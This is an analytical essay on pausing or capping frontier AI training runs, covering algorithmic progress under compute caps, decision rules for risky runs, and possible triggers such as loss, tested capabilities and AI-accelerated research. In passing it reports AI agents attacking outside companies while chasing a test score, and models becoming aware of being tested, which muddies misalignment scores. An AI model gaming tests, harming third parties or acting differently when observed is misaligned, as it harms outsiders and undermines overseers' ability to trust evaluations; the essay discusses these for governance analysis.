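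It is less clear that scale caused any of this. GPT-4 could not have carried out the Hugging Face attack, judging by how badly it handled Labenz's question about the Queen. But the newer models differ from GPT-4 in their data, reinforcement learning and tools as well as their compute. According to Anthropic, most of the 2026 Claude models used less than five times GPT-4's estimated total compute. The danger Labenz expected from a ten- to hundredfold increase in compute may have come with a much smaller one.

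### If everyone had stopped at 2×10^25 FLOP

Suppose that from March 2023 every developer had obeyed a cap of 2×10^25 FLOP on the training of any one model. If methods improve by a factor g each year, then after t years:

effective compute = 2×10^25 × g^t

The usual value of g, about 3, comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho et al., 2024), which compared hundreds of models and found that the compute needed for a given performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, effective compute at the cap grows 3^4 = 81-fold in four years. Developers would have passed ten times GPT-4's effective compute in spring 2025 and would reach a hundred times in about May 2027, all without breaking the rule.

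Published estimates of the rate range from 3 to 60, according to *The Closing Window* (2026). The low end comes from Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, and the high end from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) gives three estimates between 3 and 4. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* lists the main studies and offers its author's guess of 10, with an 80% range of 2 to 50.

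The last column of the table shows how long better methods would take to make up for a fivefold cut in compute, the largest cut a cap would have imposed on the typical Claude model of 2026.

| Gain per year | Source | Growth at the cap in four years | Time to a hundredfold | Time to make up a factor of five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.1× | Gundlach and colleagues | 19-fold | 6.2 years | 26 months |
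| 3× | *Algorithmic progress in language models* | 81-fold | 4.2 years | 18 months |
| 10× | Epoch AI (author's guess) | 10,000-fold | 2 years | 8 months |
| 60× | MIRI | 13 million-fold | 1.1 years | 5 months |

The highest rate cannot have held for four years, because someone could then now train a model as good as GPT-4 in about an hour on a single H100. MIRI's figure measures "catch-up" progress, which is how fast the compute needed to train a model of a given ability falls after somebody has reached that ability. Latecomers can use distillation, which means training a small model on a large one's answers. Epoch AI points out that distillation reduces the compute needed for known abilities but does not produce new ones. Under a cap, there would have been no larger models to distill.

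Even a rate of 3 may be too high if training runs are capped. Gundlach and colleagues trained small models with one improvement removed at a time. At a modest level of performance, all the improvements together made a modern transformer 7.9 times more efficient than an LSTM, the older design it replaced, although multiplying the separate gains would have given 21.7. The transformer's advantage grew with scale. It was 29 times more efficient at a better level of performance, and by extrapolation an early transformer would be about 350 times more efficient than an LSTM at 2023 budgets. On a logarithmic scale, the researchers attribute 88% of the progress they could account for to two changes that help more in larger runs, the transformer and DeepMind's better split between parameters and training text.

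Developers had already made both changes by 2023. If they had stopped increasing compute then, neither change would have brought further gains. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* concludes that a hard cap on training runs would work better than a rate of 3 implies. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes an extreme version, in which better algorithms help only as long as there is enough training compute to use them, and abilities then stagnate. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025), halving the growth of compute halves the growth in the length of task that a model can complete.

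These results depend on very long extrapolations. The largest models that Gundlach and colleagues trained had 29 million parameters, and Epoch AI notes that the team projected its findings across five orders of magnitude. The team also did not test better training data or reinforcement learning, which probably account for much of the progress since 2023.

Other results allow a rough check. If Patel and Han's two gains at fixed compute (12-fold from data and 3.7-fold from model design) multiply, the total is about 44-fold in six years. That is 1.9-fold a year, or roughly 13-fold in four years. Epoch AI estimates that the first reasoning models then saved about another tenfold in pretraining compute. Multiplying the two gives around 130, not far from 81. Either part could be wrong by a lot. Data gains at small scale may shrink in large runs, and reasoning models use more compute for every answer.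 But this estimate doesn't rely on any growth in the size of training runs, so the objection about scale applies much less to it.

In the two and a half years after GPT-4's release, most of the leading models, including o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, used less than three times its training compute, according to Epoch AI. Chips were scarce and reinforcement learning took little compute, so developers improved their methods instead of scaling up. These conditions were close to a loose cap on training compute, and a legal cap would have pushed developers harder to improve their methods.

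Without large experiments, developers might also have missed some methods. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* reports a University of Chicago review that found the biggest past advances needed a lot of compute to develop and test. An idea can look useless in a small run and prove valuable in a large one. However, a cap at GPT-4's scale would still allow very big experiments. A run of that size takes about 14 million H100-hours, so OpenAI's chips at the end of 2025 could have completed nearly three a day. Researchers would have missed only the ideas whose value becomes apparent above 2×10^25 FLOP, and nobody knows how many of those there are.

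AI systems could also do more of the research themselves. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, asks whether AI progress could keep accelerating with a fixed stock of chips and human researchers. In his model, this requires AI's share of research tasks and the amount of research each chip does to both grow fast enough. He expresses each condition as a ratio that must be above 1. The first ratio is 3.45, while the second is just above the threshold at 1.07, with a 95% range of 0.45 to 2.52. Progress accelerates by itself in 49% of his simulations. It never does so in the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency gains, and it does in 85% of the fifth with the fastest. The model covers the compute used to run AI researchers and leaves out limits on training, so it can't show what a training cap would do. But a cap would have left developers with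 spare chips for running AI researchers, once they had AI capable of doing the research.

A cap would probably have delayed models like those of 2026 by between eight months and a few years. OpenAI's mathematics results are the most likely exception, since they came from a model with a much lower pretraining loss than GPT-4's. It is unclear whether better data alone could have lowered the loss that far. A government that wanted to hold abilities at the 2023 level would have had to keep lowering the cap, as *The Closing Window* recommends when dangerous models get cheaper to train. With training methods becoming three times as efficient each year, the cap would fall in four years to about 2.5×10^23 FLOP, less than GPT-3 took in 2020.

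### How the 2023 premises have held up

Labenz's claim that nobody could say what larger models would do has held up well. Patel's Skeptic was wrong by many orders of magnitude about scientific papers, Ord expected a slowdown just before progress accelerated, and OpenAI did not foresee its own mathematics results. Believers in scaling were right that models would keep improving. But no well-known forecast from 2023 predicted which abilities would arrive when, and a developer needs to know that before a training run.

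The claim that developers can't reliably control their models is much better supported than it was in 2023, when Labenz could show only that GPT-4 obeyed users it should have refused. Since then, agents have attacked outside companies without being told to, and OpenAI took a week to trace one attack to its own agents. These attacks don't prove that a model would set out to deceive its developer. If METR is right about why the agents attacked, they were trying to do well on a test and ignored everything else, which is a more ordinary failure than deception but did real damage.

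The claim that GPT-4 had unused value looks weaker as a reason to stop. GPT-4 probably had uses that nobody had tried yet, and most American firms still don't use AI. But the customers who tripled OpenAI's revenue in a year were buying newer models, and GPT-4 could not have proved new theorems. People would have lost more than Labenz expected if developers had stopped scaling in 2023. How much more depends on the cap, since better methods would have delivered some of those benefits later anyway.

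His choice of training compute as the thing to limit also looks weaker. GPT-4.5 used more compute than GPT-5 but worried people less. Someone watching only for training runs of 2×10^26 FLOP would have noticed Grok 3 in 2025 but might have missed several of the models that later caused trouble.

It is still unknown whether scaling will cause permanent harm. Hugging Face recovered, and no incident so far has done damage on the scale Yudkowsky fears. That is mild evidence against the most pessimistic views, but even with a 5% chance of catastrophe every year since GPT-4 came out, the odds of reaching December 2026 without one would have been better than four in five. It is also unknown whether a pause would have produced the understanding Labenz wanted, because nobody paused for long enough to find out.

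## How to decide when the outcome is uncertain

A developer can't know whether a training run a hundred times the size of GPT-4's will disappoint, help or do serious harm, but it still has to decide whether to do it. Established rules for choosing under uncertainty can lead to different decisions about the same run, mostly because they treat small chances of disaster differently.

### One run, three outcomes

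| Outcome | If the developer runs now | If it waits |
|---|---|---|
| Little gain | It loses money and chip time | It saves the money and misses almost nothing |
| Steady gain | Users get a better model, and the developer earns more | Users get the benefits later, and some people miss them altogether |
| Dangerous jump | The model does harm that may be permanent | Nobody suffers the harm yet, and researchers may find a way to prevent it |

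Waiting is better in the first and third rows and worse in the second. To weigh the rows against each other, the developer needs a probability and a value for each. The numbers below are illustrative, in arbitrary units, and do not estimate the risk of any real run.

Suppose the run has a 4% chance of catastrophe, which would cost 2,000. The other 96% splits evenly between little gain, worth 20, and steady gain, worth 180, so a run that avoids catastrophe is worth 100 on average. Never running is worth 0. The expected value of running now is each result multiplied by its probability:

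0.96 × 100 − 0.04 × 2,000 = 96 − 80 = 16

Running now is therefore slightly better than never running. If the chance of catastrophe were above 4.8%, it would be worse.

Now suppose the developer can wait, at a cost of 5, while researchers build a test. The test stops 75% of bad runs, but it also stops 10% of good ones by mistake. The good runs that pass contribute 0.96 × 0.90 × 100 = 86.4, and the bad runs that slip through cost 0.04 × 0.25 × 2,000 = 20. Waiting is worth:

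86.4 − 20 − 5 = 61.4

That is almost four times the value of running now, even though the test misses a quarter of the bad runs and about three-quarters of the runs it stops would have been fine. These false alarms matter little because a catastrophe does twenty times as much harm as a good run does good.

If the test stops only 10% of bad runs, waiting is worth much less:

86.4 − 72 − 5 = 9.4

This is worse than running now. The test stops good and bad runs at the same rate, so the developer would learn just as much by cancelling one run in ten at random. If the developer realised this and ignored the test, it would end up with 11, which is the 16 from running minus the 5 lost by waiting.

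A pause is useful only if the developer would act on what people learn during it. Its net value is the benefit of that learning minus the losses from the delay. Nobody knows how close today's tests come to stopping 75% of bad runs.

### Option value

Economists call the benefit of keeping a choice open until more is known "option value." In 1974 Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher worked out the idea for land use. A government that leaves an old forest standing can still cut it down next year, but it can't undo the cutting. If the government expects to learn more, leaving the forest standing is worth more than a simple comparison of expected benefits would show. This is true even if the government doesn't mind taking risks.

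In the example, waiting is worth 61.4 with the good test and 11 if nobody learns anything, so the option value is 50.4. Waiting is better than running now as long as the loss from delay is below 50.4, about ten times the assumed loss of 5.

Arrow and Fisher's argument for waiting applies only when a step is irreversible and people can learn more without taking it. Clearing a forest meets both conditions, since the loss is permanent and ecologists can study the forest while it stands. A training run may not meet the second, because some dangers might appear only in a model that nobody has built. If researchers can learn about larger models only by training them, waiting has little option value, and the developer would do better to train a somewhat larger model and study that.

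Waiting can have irreversible effects too. Deaths during a delay can't be undone, and a temporary ban may become permanent. Option value therefore favours whichever decision leaves more choices available later, which isn't always a pause.

### Precaution and maximin

Calculating expected value requires a probability of catastrophe, and some people would rather not rely on one. The precautionary principle is to slow down and learn more when an activity could cause irreparable harm. *The right way to regulate AI*, in the Oman Observer, says that the signers of the 2023 pause letter were following this principle.

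The usual objection is that almost anything could cause irreparable harm, so the principle would forbid too much if it applied to every conceivable harm. Limiting it to harms above some likelihood would still require someone to estimate that likelihood.

Both choices can also carry a risk of irreparable harm. McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, points out that superintelligent AI could reduce most other threats to humanity. Delay would give researchers more time to make AI safe, but it would also leave people exposed for longer to dangers such as synthetic biology. McAleese concludes that delay tends to lower the total risk if the risk from AI is high relative to the other risks combined. This rule is sensible, but applying it requires estimates of those risks, which the precautionary principle was supposed to avoid.

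Under maximin, a stricter rule, the developer chooses the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Running could end at −2,000 and waiting for the test at −2,005, while never running is worth 0, so the developer would never run. It would make the same choice if the chance of catastrophe were one in a billion, or if a good outcome were worth a million. Even a perfect test would not change the decision, because the worst result of waiting would then be −5.

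This is the standard objection to maximin, and a strong one. The rule also depends on treating "never run" as safe. If an engineered pandemic could kill everyone in a world without advanced AI, every option has the same worst case, and maximin gives no reason to prefer one.

The philosopher John Rawls, who used maximin in his theory of justice, defended it only for unusual situations in which people have little reason to trust any probabilities, care little about gains above the minimum they can secure, and face outcomes they could hardly accept. The first and third conditions arguably hold for a very large training run, but the second doesn't hold for anyone who expects AI to cure diseases.

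A milder rule is to set a ceiling on the chance of catastrophe and use expected value to decide below it. In the example, a run that passes the better test still has a 1.1% chance of catastrophe, so a ceiling of 1% would block it and a ceiling of 2% would allow it. People who adopt this rule still have to agree on the ceiling.

### How much risk growth can justify

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the Stanford economist Charles Jones asks how great a risk of extinction people should accept for faster economic growth. In his first model, each year of using advanced AI raises consumption by 10% and brings a 1% chance that everyone dies. He says the risk figure is made up. Americans value a year of life at roughly $250,000, about six times what an average person consumes in a year. The expected loss of life from a year of AI is therefore equivalent to 1% × 6 = 6% of consumption, which is less than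 the 10% gain, so the year of AI is worth having. At a 2% risk, the loss is 12%, which is more than the gain, so people should stop at once.

If AI carries a 1% risk of extinction each year, the right time to stop using it depends on how quickly extra money loses its value as people get richer, which economists measure with a number called γ (gamma). If γ is 1, doubling your income benefits you about as much whether you are poor or rich. People should then use AI for 40 years, become 55 times richer, and accept a one-in-three chance of extinction. If γ is 2, extra money loses its value faster, and they should stop after four and a half years, when they are 57% richer and have taken a 4% risk of extinction.

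Jones's second model is closer to a decision about one training run, because the whole risk comes at once. This table gives the highest chance of extinction that would be worth accepting:

| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth, death rate halved | Unlimited consumption | Unlimited consumption, death rate halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 27% | 2.6% | 27% |

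Much economic research uses values of γ above 1. With a γ of 2 or more, even unlimited wealth justifies very little risk by itself, because there is a limit to how much good a person can get from money. Longer lives justify much more risk. In Jones's model, halving the death rate raises life expectancy from 100 years to 200, and people can weigh the extra years directly against the chance of dying.

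In the worked example, where the risk is 4%, a society with a γ of 2 would accept the gamble for 10% growth, but one with a γ of 3 would refuse. A single training run is unlikely to bring 10% growth permanently, so both societies' risk limits are probably too high for a real training decision.

Jones treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population. Many people would find extinction worse, and he says this could lower the acceptable risks. He also leaves out safety research and the possibility of waiting until the risk is lower. Houlden (2024), in *‘The AI Dilemma’*, extended the model to decisions about pausing, then reported in 2025 that an error in the code had affected those results. In the corrected version, a pause is worthwhile in some cases. Results that depend on details like this are more useful for showing which factors matter than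 for setting the length of a pause.

### Learning before adoption

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2023), Daron Acemoglu, an economist who signed the pause letter, and Lensman add the learning that Jones leaves out. Their model economy has many sectors, each of which can switch to a new technology that grows faster than the old one but may turn out to be disastrous. If it does, some sectors that have switched can't switch back. Each year without a disaster makes people a little more confident that none is coming.

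In the paper's numerical example, the technology has a 20% chance of being disastrous, and a disaster would take 20 years to appear on average. If nothing has gone wrong after 20 years, the chance falls to about 8%, and after 40 years to about 3%. A disaster would cause damage in a sector worth one to five times its output, and half the sectors that had adopted the technology would be unable to stop using it.

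The best policy is to adopt slowly at first, then faster. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology adds 0.6 percentage points to annual growth, and nearly 60 years if it adds 1.8. The more promising technology takes longer because the harm it could do grows along with its abilities. Most of its benefits also lie far in the future, so a short delay sacrifices relatively little. The version Acemoglu and Lensman published a year later (2024) limits this result to cases where the potential damage is large.

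The example's starting point partly explains why these delays look extreme. In the example, the new technology is no better than the old one in the first year, whereas GPT-4 was useful on the day it came out. People in the example therefore lose very little by waiting, and under the paper's formula, no sector should adopt the technology for about 18 years in the slower-growth case.

The model is also about using a technology, not training a larger version of it. In the model, the technology keeps improving while people wait to adopt it, whereas Labenz wanted people to adopt GPT-4 widely while developers stopped improving it. But the modeled harm grows with the technology's ability, which gives some support to his view that society should be more cautious about stronger systems.

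The model's most doubtful assumption for AI is that people learn about the technology at the same rate no matter how many sectors adopt it. Acemoglu and Lensman admit that early use may speed up learning or add to the risk. If people learned mainly through use, it would make sense to adopt the technology early in a few low-risk sectors. In the model, companies tend to adopt too quickly because they bear only part of the damage.

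### Lives lost to delay

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares building superintelligence to a risky operation on a patient who will die without it. About 170,000 people die every day. He assumes that a successful superintelligence would cut everyone's death rate to that of a healthy 20-year-old, which would raise average remaining life expectancy from 40 years to about 1,400.

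If the only choices are to launch now or never, launching increases life expectancy as long as the chance of killing everyone is below 97%, because 1 − 40/1,400 ≈ 0.97. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%.

Bostrom then allows safety research to reduce the risk over time. In his simplest version, the best time to wait is:

t = (1/r) × ln[p(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)]

Here p is the risk today and r is the rate at which research reduces it. m₀ and m₁ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch. If the formula gives a negative number, the best choice is to launch at once.

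With a 20% risk that falls by a tenth each year, the best delay is about eight months. One person in 40 dies during each year of waiting, while research removes about two percentage points of risk in the first year and less each year after.

An annual death rate of one in 40 is far too high, though. About 170,000 people die each day, which is about 62 million a year, or roughly one in 130 of the world's 8.2 billion people. Bostrom gets the higher rate by spreading deaths evenly over time, but most people alive today are fairly young and will die decades from now. At the actual rate, his formula gives a best wait of about eleven years instead of eight months. The death rate of people now alive will rise as they age, which shortens the best wait somewhat, but it would probably still be several years.

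His other adjustments have smaller effects in this case. Valuing future years 3% less for each year of delay lengthens the wait to 2.6 years, according to the tables in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. If life after a successful launch is also twice as good, the best choice is to launch at once. Adding a moderate aversion to risking one's life brings the wait back to about a year.

In a more detailed model, Bostrom separates the time before AGI exists from a pause between building it and deploying it widely. He expects safety research to go fastest just after AGI arrives, when researchers can study the real system and use it in their work. He advises being "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning developing AGI quickly and then perhaps pausing before deployment, which is almost the reverse of what Labenz wanted.

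The lengths of these later pauses depend largely on Bostrom's assumptions. He assumes that research cuts the risk at a rate of 70% a year for the first 3.6 months after AGI arrives, then 25% a year for another year, and much more slowly afterwards. The best pause often lasts 3.6 months or 1.3 years, ending exactly when one of those two fast periods ends. If researchers could learn just as much from weaker models, there would be much less reason to hurry to AGI.

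Bostrom also adds safety tests, and his results resemble those of the worked example. His tests are weak, since a system with a 20% chance of causing catastrophe passes 80% of the time. They shorten the average wait from 6.3 years to 4.2 in one scenario and lengthen it from 3.9 years to about 5 in another. In both scenarios the outcome is slightly better with tests, because the decision-maker can launch early after good results and hold back after bad ones. This favours a pause whose length depends on evidence over a fixed one, such as the six-month pause in the 2023 letter.

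These calculations count only people alive now. In 2003 Bostrom showed that even very long delays could be worthwhile if they lowered existential risk and we also counted future generations. The mathematician Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead!*, objects strongly to leaving those generations out. He also thinks, though he cites no survey, that most people offered the chance to live to 1,000 would not accept even a 1% risk of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030. Regardless of the calculations, he wants a solid majority of the world's population to consent before anyone builds superintelligence. Bostrom does not discuss consent, although he says that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

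### What delaying one run costs

Bostrom's death toll is relevant to a single training run only if delaying the run delays the cures. In the strongest case, a year's pause would delay by a year a technology that would prevent every death, and 62 million people would die as a result. Each percentage point of extinction risk equals 82 million expected deaths, so the pause would prevent as many expected deaths as it caused if it cut the risk by about three-quarters of a percentage point. This calculation counts only people alive today and treats every death alike.

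The link between AI progress and lives saved is weaker in practice. Some deaths have causes that medicine can't fix, and new treatments need trials and factories before they reach most patients. Another model or laboratory might also make the same discoveries. If a year's pause delayed only a tenth of the benefit, cutting the risk by less than 0.1 percentage points would be enough to justify it. But it is unclear whether a pause would achieve even that if nobody used the time well.

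A pause can have other drawbacks. Gans (2024) cites a study that found patenting of medical implants fell by 35% after an extension of product liability law became possible. The threat of a rule can evidently slow useful work before the rule takes effect. Bostrom warns that if a pause comes too early and seems pointless, people may refuse another one when they need it. He also worries that a temporary halt could go on indefinitely if each new group of decision-makers finds its own reason to wait. The calculation also changes if one developer stops while its rivals continue.

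### One large step or several small ones

In 1954 the United States tested a thermonuclear bomb called Castle Bravo at Bikini Atoll. *Which Future?* (Nielsen, 2026) recounts that the bomb's designers expected a blast of 6 megatons and got 15. The fallout killed people and caused serious radiation exposure in more than a thousand others. Testing a smaller bomb with the same fuel might have revealed the mistake with much less harm.

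A developer could likewise reach a hundred times GPT-4's training compute in several steps and test the model after each one. If it trains every model from scratch, the extra compute is surprisingly modest:

| Number of runs | Increase per run | Total compute, in GPT-4 runs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100-fold | 100 |
| 2 | 10-fold | 110 |
| 4 | 3.2-fold | 145 |
| 8 | 1.8-fold | 226 |

Four runs take 45% more compute than one, because the last run uses most of the compute. At the rental prices given earlier, the total would rise from $2.8 billion to about $4.1 billion, though the developer could sell the intermediate models. The delay is probably a bigger drawback than the added expense, since each model must be trained and tested before the next run can begin.

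Small steps make the developer less likely to go far past the point where a model becomes dangerous. If this point is equally likely to fall within any of the four smaller steps, a single hundredfold run would typically overshoot it by a factor of ten, and a 3.2-fold step by a factor of about 1.8.

Suppose, in the units of the worked example, that a model just past the danger point does 200 of harm instead of 2,000, and that the developer then notices and stops. If each of the four rounds of testing reduces the value by 5, the series is worth about 96 − 8 − 20 = 68, compared with 16 for one large run. But if the first dangerous model does the full 2,000 of harm, the series is worth 96 − 80 − 20 = −4. Small steps are therefore worth the delay only if they make the first failure less harmful or let the developer anticipate it.

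Testing between steps can still miss a new ability, as OpenAI's mathematics results showed. A small increase in compute can also produce a large increase in ability, as happened when reinforcement learning produced o3. A developer that wants small steps should therefore limit how much tested ability increases between models, as well as how much compute increases.

A long pause followed by one huge training run would be the worst combination. Bostrom lists this kind of overhang among the ways a pause could backfire, and adds that the world would have had no practice with intermediate models. Christiano's proposed limit on the growth of effective compute would rule out such a jump.

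### The disputed inputs

The worked example also indicates how far an estimate has to move before the best choice changes. Each row of this table starts from the case where the test stops 75% of bad runs and changes only one number.

| Input | Value in the example | Run now if it is | Never run if it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of catastrophe | 4% | Below 1% | Above 14% |
| Cost of catastrophe | 2,000 | Below about 490 | Above about 8,100 |
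| Bad runs the test stops | 75% | Below 18% | – |
| Cost of waiting | 5 | Above about 50 | – |

Estimates of the chance of catastrophe span this whole range. Yudkowsky is so sure of disaster that no ordinary test would persuade him to allow a run that might produce superhuman AI. Acemoglu and Lensman cite a 2022 survey in which the median AI expert put the existential risk from AI as a whole at about 10%. If that risk fell evenly on the next ten large runs, each would carry about 1%, which is almost exactly the level at which running now and waiting for the test are equally good. If most of it fell on one run, that run would be far too dangerous to start without a much better test. A developer therefore needs to know which run is dangerous, and can't learn that from loss forecasts.

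The harm assigned to a catastrophe depends partly on whose interests are counted. Someone who includes all future generations will put it far above 8,100 and refuse any run with a 4% chance of ending humanity. People can also disagree because they have different things at stake. Bostrom points out that the old and the sick have more reason than the young to want superintelligence soon. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, found that risks of a few percent could easily be a rational gamble for humanity, but that selfish people who value their own survival should be willing to gamble even more. That is a reason not to leave the choice entirely to executives, who would also gain money and fame from success.

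People who disagree about how much is lost by waiting mostly disagree about how much AI will advance medicine. In Jones's model, faster growth alone justifies little risk unless γ is close to 1, but a large increase in lifespan justifies a great deal. Someone who thinks the next model will bring such an increase closer therefore has reason to accept much more risk by hurrying than someone who expects only a slightly better programming assistant.

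The dispute about how much researchers can learn without training larger models may be the easiest to narrow with evidence. If they can develop a good test on existing models, even a fairly small chance of catastrophe justifies waiting for that test. If they can learn only from larger models, the developer should train a slightly larger one and test again. Before the next run, a developer can investigate this with models it already has, by building a test on one generation and checking whether it works on the next, stronger one.

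## What should be shown before a larger training run

A developer that is willing to wait for evidence has to settle in advance both what it will measure to decide when to stop and what proof would let it start again. The 2023 proposals gave little detail on either. By late 2026 the companies themselves had begun to give more specifics.

### Four possible triggers

| Trigger | What it measures | When a developer can read it | Main weakness |
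|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Operations used in training | Before the run | Better methods give the same ability for fewer operations |
| Pretraining loss | How badly the model predicts text | As a forecast before the run, then throughout pretraining | Leaves out reinforcement learning |
| Tested capabilities | What the model can do in trials | Partly on saved copies, fully only after all training | Misses abilities that nobody tests for |
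| AI's part in AI research | How much models speed up work on their successors | After researchers have used a model for a while | Only the company has the data |

### Training compute

Compute is the only one of the four that a developer knows before training starts. It is also hard to hide, because a very large run needs so many chips and so much power.

Sara Hooker, who then led the AI company Cohere's research lab, argued in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that a fixed number of FLOP is a poor guide to risk because the relation between compute and ability keeps changing. One of her examples is Falcon 180B, a 2023 model that Meta's Llama 3 8B outperformed a year later. By the rule C ≈ 6ND, Falcon took about 3.8×10^24 FLOP to train and the Llama model about 7×10^23, a fifth as much. A limit between those two figures would have blocked Falcon while allowing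 the more capable Llama model.

Hooker suggested a threshold that moves with the models released each year, combined with other measures of risk. A moving threshold suits a duty to report, because it always picks out the largest models. It makes less sense as a reason to stop training. Some models would exceed it every year, however harmless they were, and if all models became dangerous at once, most would still fall below it.

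Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, similarly argued that governments were writing rules on the assumption that larger pretraining runs were the way to more advanced AI, just as companies were turning to reasoning models. The Claude models of 2026 are evidence for both critics' views, since most of them would have fit under a limit of ten times GPT-4's compute. Kaplan, who disclosed this, still thinks compute may be the most important resource in AI research, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026). A large planned run is therefore a good reason to schedule tests, but its size alone is a weak reason to stop it.

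### Pretraining loss

Pachocki, at OpenAI, proposed that developers agree on a first limit based on loss and other measurements, though he did not name a number. None of them would cross it until people's ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a concrete milestone. They would then set the next limit.

Loss has an advantage over compute as the basis for a limit. If a developer finds a method that halves the operations needed, its compute falls but its loss doesn't get worse, so it can't use the method to evade a limit based on loss. A METR employee, writing in a personal capacity and quoted by Mowshowitz, preferred loss for this reason, since much of the recent acceleration seems to come from efficiency.

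Kaplan replied that loss has three drawbacks as a limit. The most serious is that it doesn't reflect the capabilities that reinforcement learning adds. A limit between 0.876 and 0.902 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, even though o3 scored 12 points higher on Anthropic's capability index. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) quotes Kaplan's conclusion that loss tends to set a lower bound on what a model can do but no upper bound. So a very low loss is a good reason to stop and test the model, but a higher loss doesn't show that testing is unnecessary.

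Developers could also cheat. Kaplan thinks a company could change its training in ways that make the loss look worse without weakening the model, at almost no cost. For example, it might leave text that resembles the test text out of pretraining and add it in a later stage. Pachocki himself says new methods can blur the line between stages.

Kaplan's remaining worry is that a limit on pretraining would push companies to do more reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to produce models that pursue the wrong goals. 凤凰网科技 reports that Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments, the practice settings in which a model earns rewards, and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to recent incidents. Anthropic's automated misalignment scores, which IT之家 lists, also fell as its pretrained models got larger:

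| Model | Misalignment score |
|---|---|
| Haiku 5.5 | 3.19 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 3.10 |
| Opus 5.5 | 2.79 |
| Fable 5.2 | 2.67 |

If larger pretrained models really behave better, a limit on loss could make AI less safe. But Kaplan warns that models have also become more aware of being tested, so it is unclear how much of the apparent improvement is real.

A shared limit would also need a shared test, because each company now measures loss on its own text. An independent body could test every model on the same secret text and measure loss per character instead of per token, so that differences between tokenizers wouldn't distort the comparison. For example, a model with a loss of 0.76 per token at 4 characters per token and a model with a loss of 0.80 per token at 4.2 characters per token both have a loss of about 0.19 per character. A company whose training data happened to resemble the secret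 text would still look further ahead than it was.

Kaplan's objections are convincing against a limit based on loss alone, which Pachocki never proposed. Kaplan would add a score for general ability after all training, direct tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and an estimate of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Outside auditors working inside the companies would check the results for models that nobody else can use.

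### Tested capabilities

Limits on what AI can do address people's fears most directly. Amodei wants a government agency to set them. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, by Altman and Brockman, proposes a limit on how far AI can exceed people's abilities, which could rise as safety methods improve and people become more capable. Before passing each threshold, a developer would have to show that it had sufficient safeguards.

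They have not said how to compare a model's capability with a person's. Altman calls the proposal "a high-level idea" whose details will matter a lot, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). Business Standard notes that nobody has agreed how much more capable than humans a system may become before it should face restrictions. The comparison is awkward because today's models can prove new theorems but still fail at ordinary office work, and any single number has to average the two.

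The Epoch Capabilities Index, which Kaplan suggests using, is an average of this kind. A comment on the Effective Altruism Forum, *general capability and capabilities generally have no good y*, compares the index to IQ. The steps between scores depend on the statistical model used to produce them, so a rise from 115 to 130 need not be the same gain as a rise from 85 to 100. A law that allowed a ten-point rise each year would therefore not allow the same amount of progress each year.

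General ability is also getting harder to measure. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a set of third-party notes, reports that most tests in the index are too easy for Claude Mythos Preview, which makes the model's score less certain. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that the abilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure as well. A limit on general ability is therefore least precise at the frontier, where a developer would need it.

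Thresholds for specific abilities avoid the averaging in a general score. For example, an agency could ask whether a model can break into a well-defended company network without human help, and require stronger safeguards if it can. Such thresholds are a better basis for a decision than any general score, but they only cover dangers that someone has already thought of.

### AI's part in building its successors

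If models do more of the work on their successors, a company may cross every other threshold faster than its safety staff can respond. METR spent part of 2026 inside Anthropic trying to measure this. It concluded that the company's models were improving about twice as fast (range 1.3 to 3 times) as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI probably caused most of the speedup. Anthropic had earlier credited its acceleration to human researchers.

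The estimate also depends on which models one counts. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi traces it through three documents from that autumn. Anthropic estimated a speedup of 1.5 or more in its report on Opus 5.5, and about 1.7 in a later report on a Haiku model. The estimate rose to about 1.9 once METR included recent models that Anthropic had not released. Someone who tracked only public models could argue that nothing had changed except for one jump with Mythos.

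Outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic removed parts of the published report, including METR's analysis of what might slow progress. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish said that publishing the causes would give others a roadmap for going faster, as quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). That concern is reasonable, but it means outsiders must take the key evidence on trust.

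To address this danger, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it to make later models more capable. This delay doesn't depend on any measurement of the speedup. Amodei wants a law that would make every frontier company wait 60 to 90 days.

The effect of a wait depends on how much better the new model is. Suppose it doubles the speed of research compared with the old one. While they wait, researchers keep using the old model and do half as much each day, so every two days of waiting cost them one day of progress:

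| | New model doubles research speed | New model adds 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait | 7 days lost | 2 days lost |
| 60-day wait | 30 days lost | 10 days lost |
| 90-day wait | 45 days lost | 15 days lost |

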